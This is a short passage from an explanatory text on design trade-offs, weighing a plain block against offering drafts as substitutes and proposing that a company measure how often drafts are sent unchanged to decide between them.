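In other cases a plain block may be better than a poor substitute, and a designer can choose between them for each kind of action. With the costs in the model, drafts are worth offering if people use more than a fifth of them. A company could estimate that share by counting the drafts in its records that people send unchanged, and go back to blocking where the share is too low.
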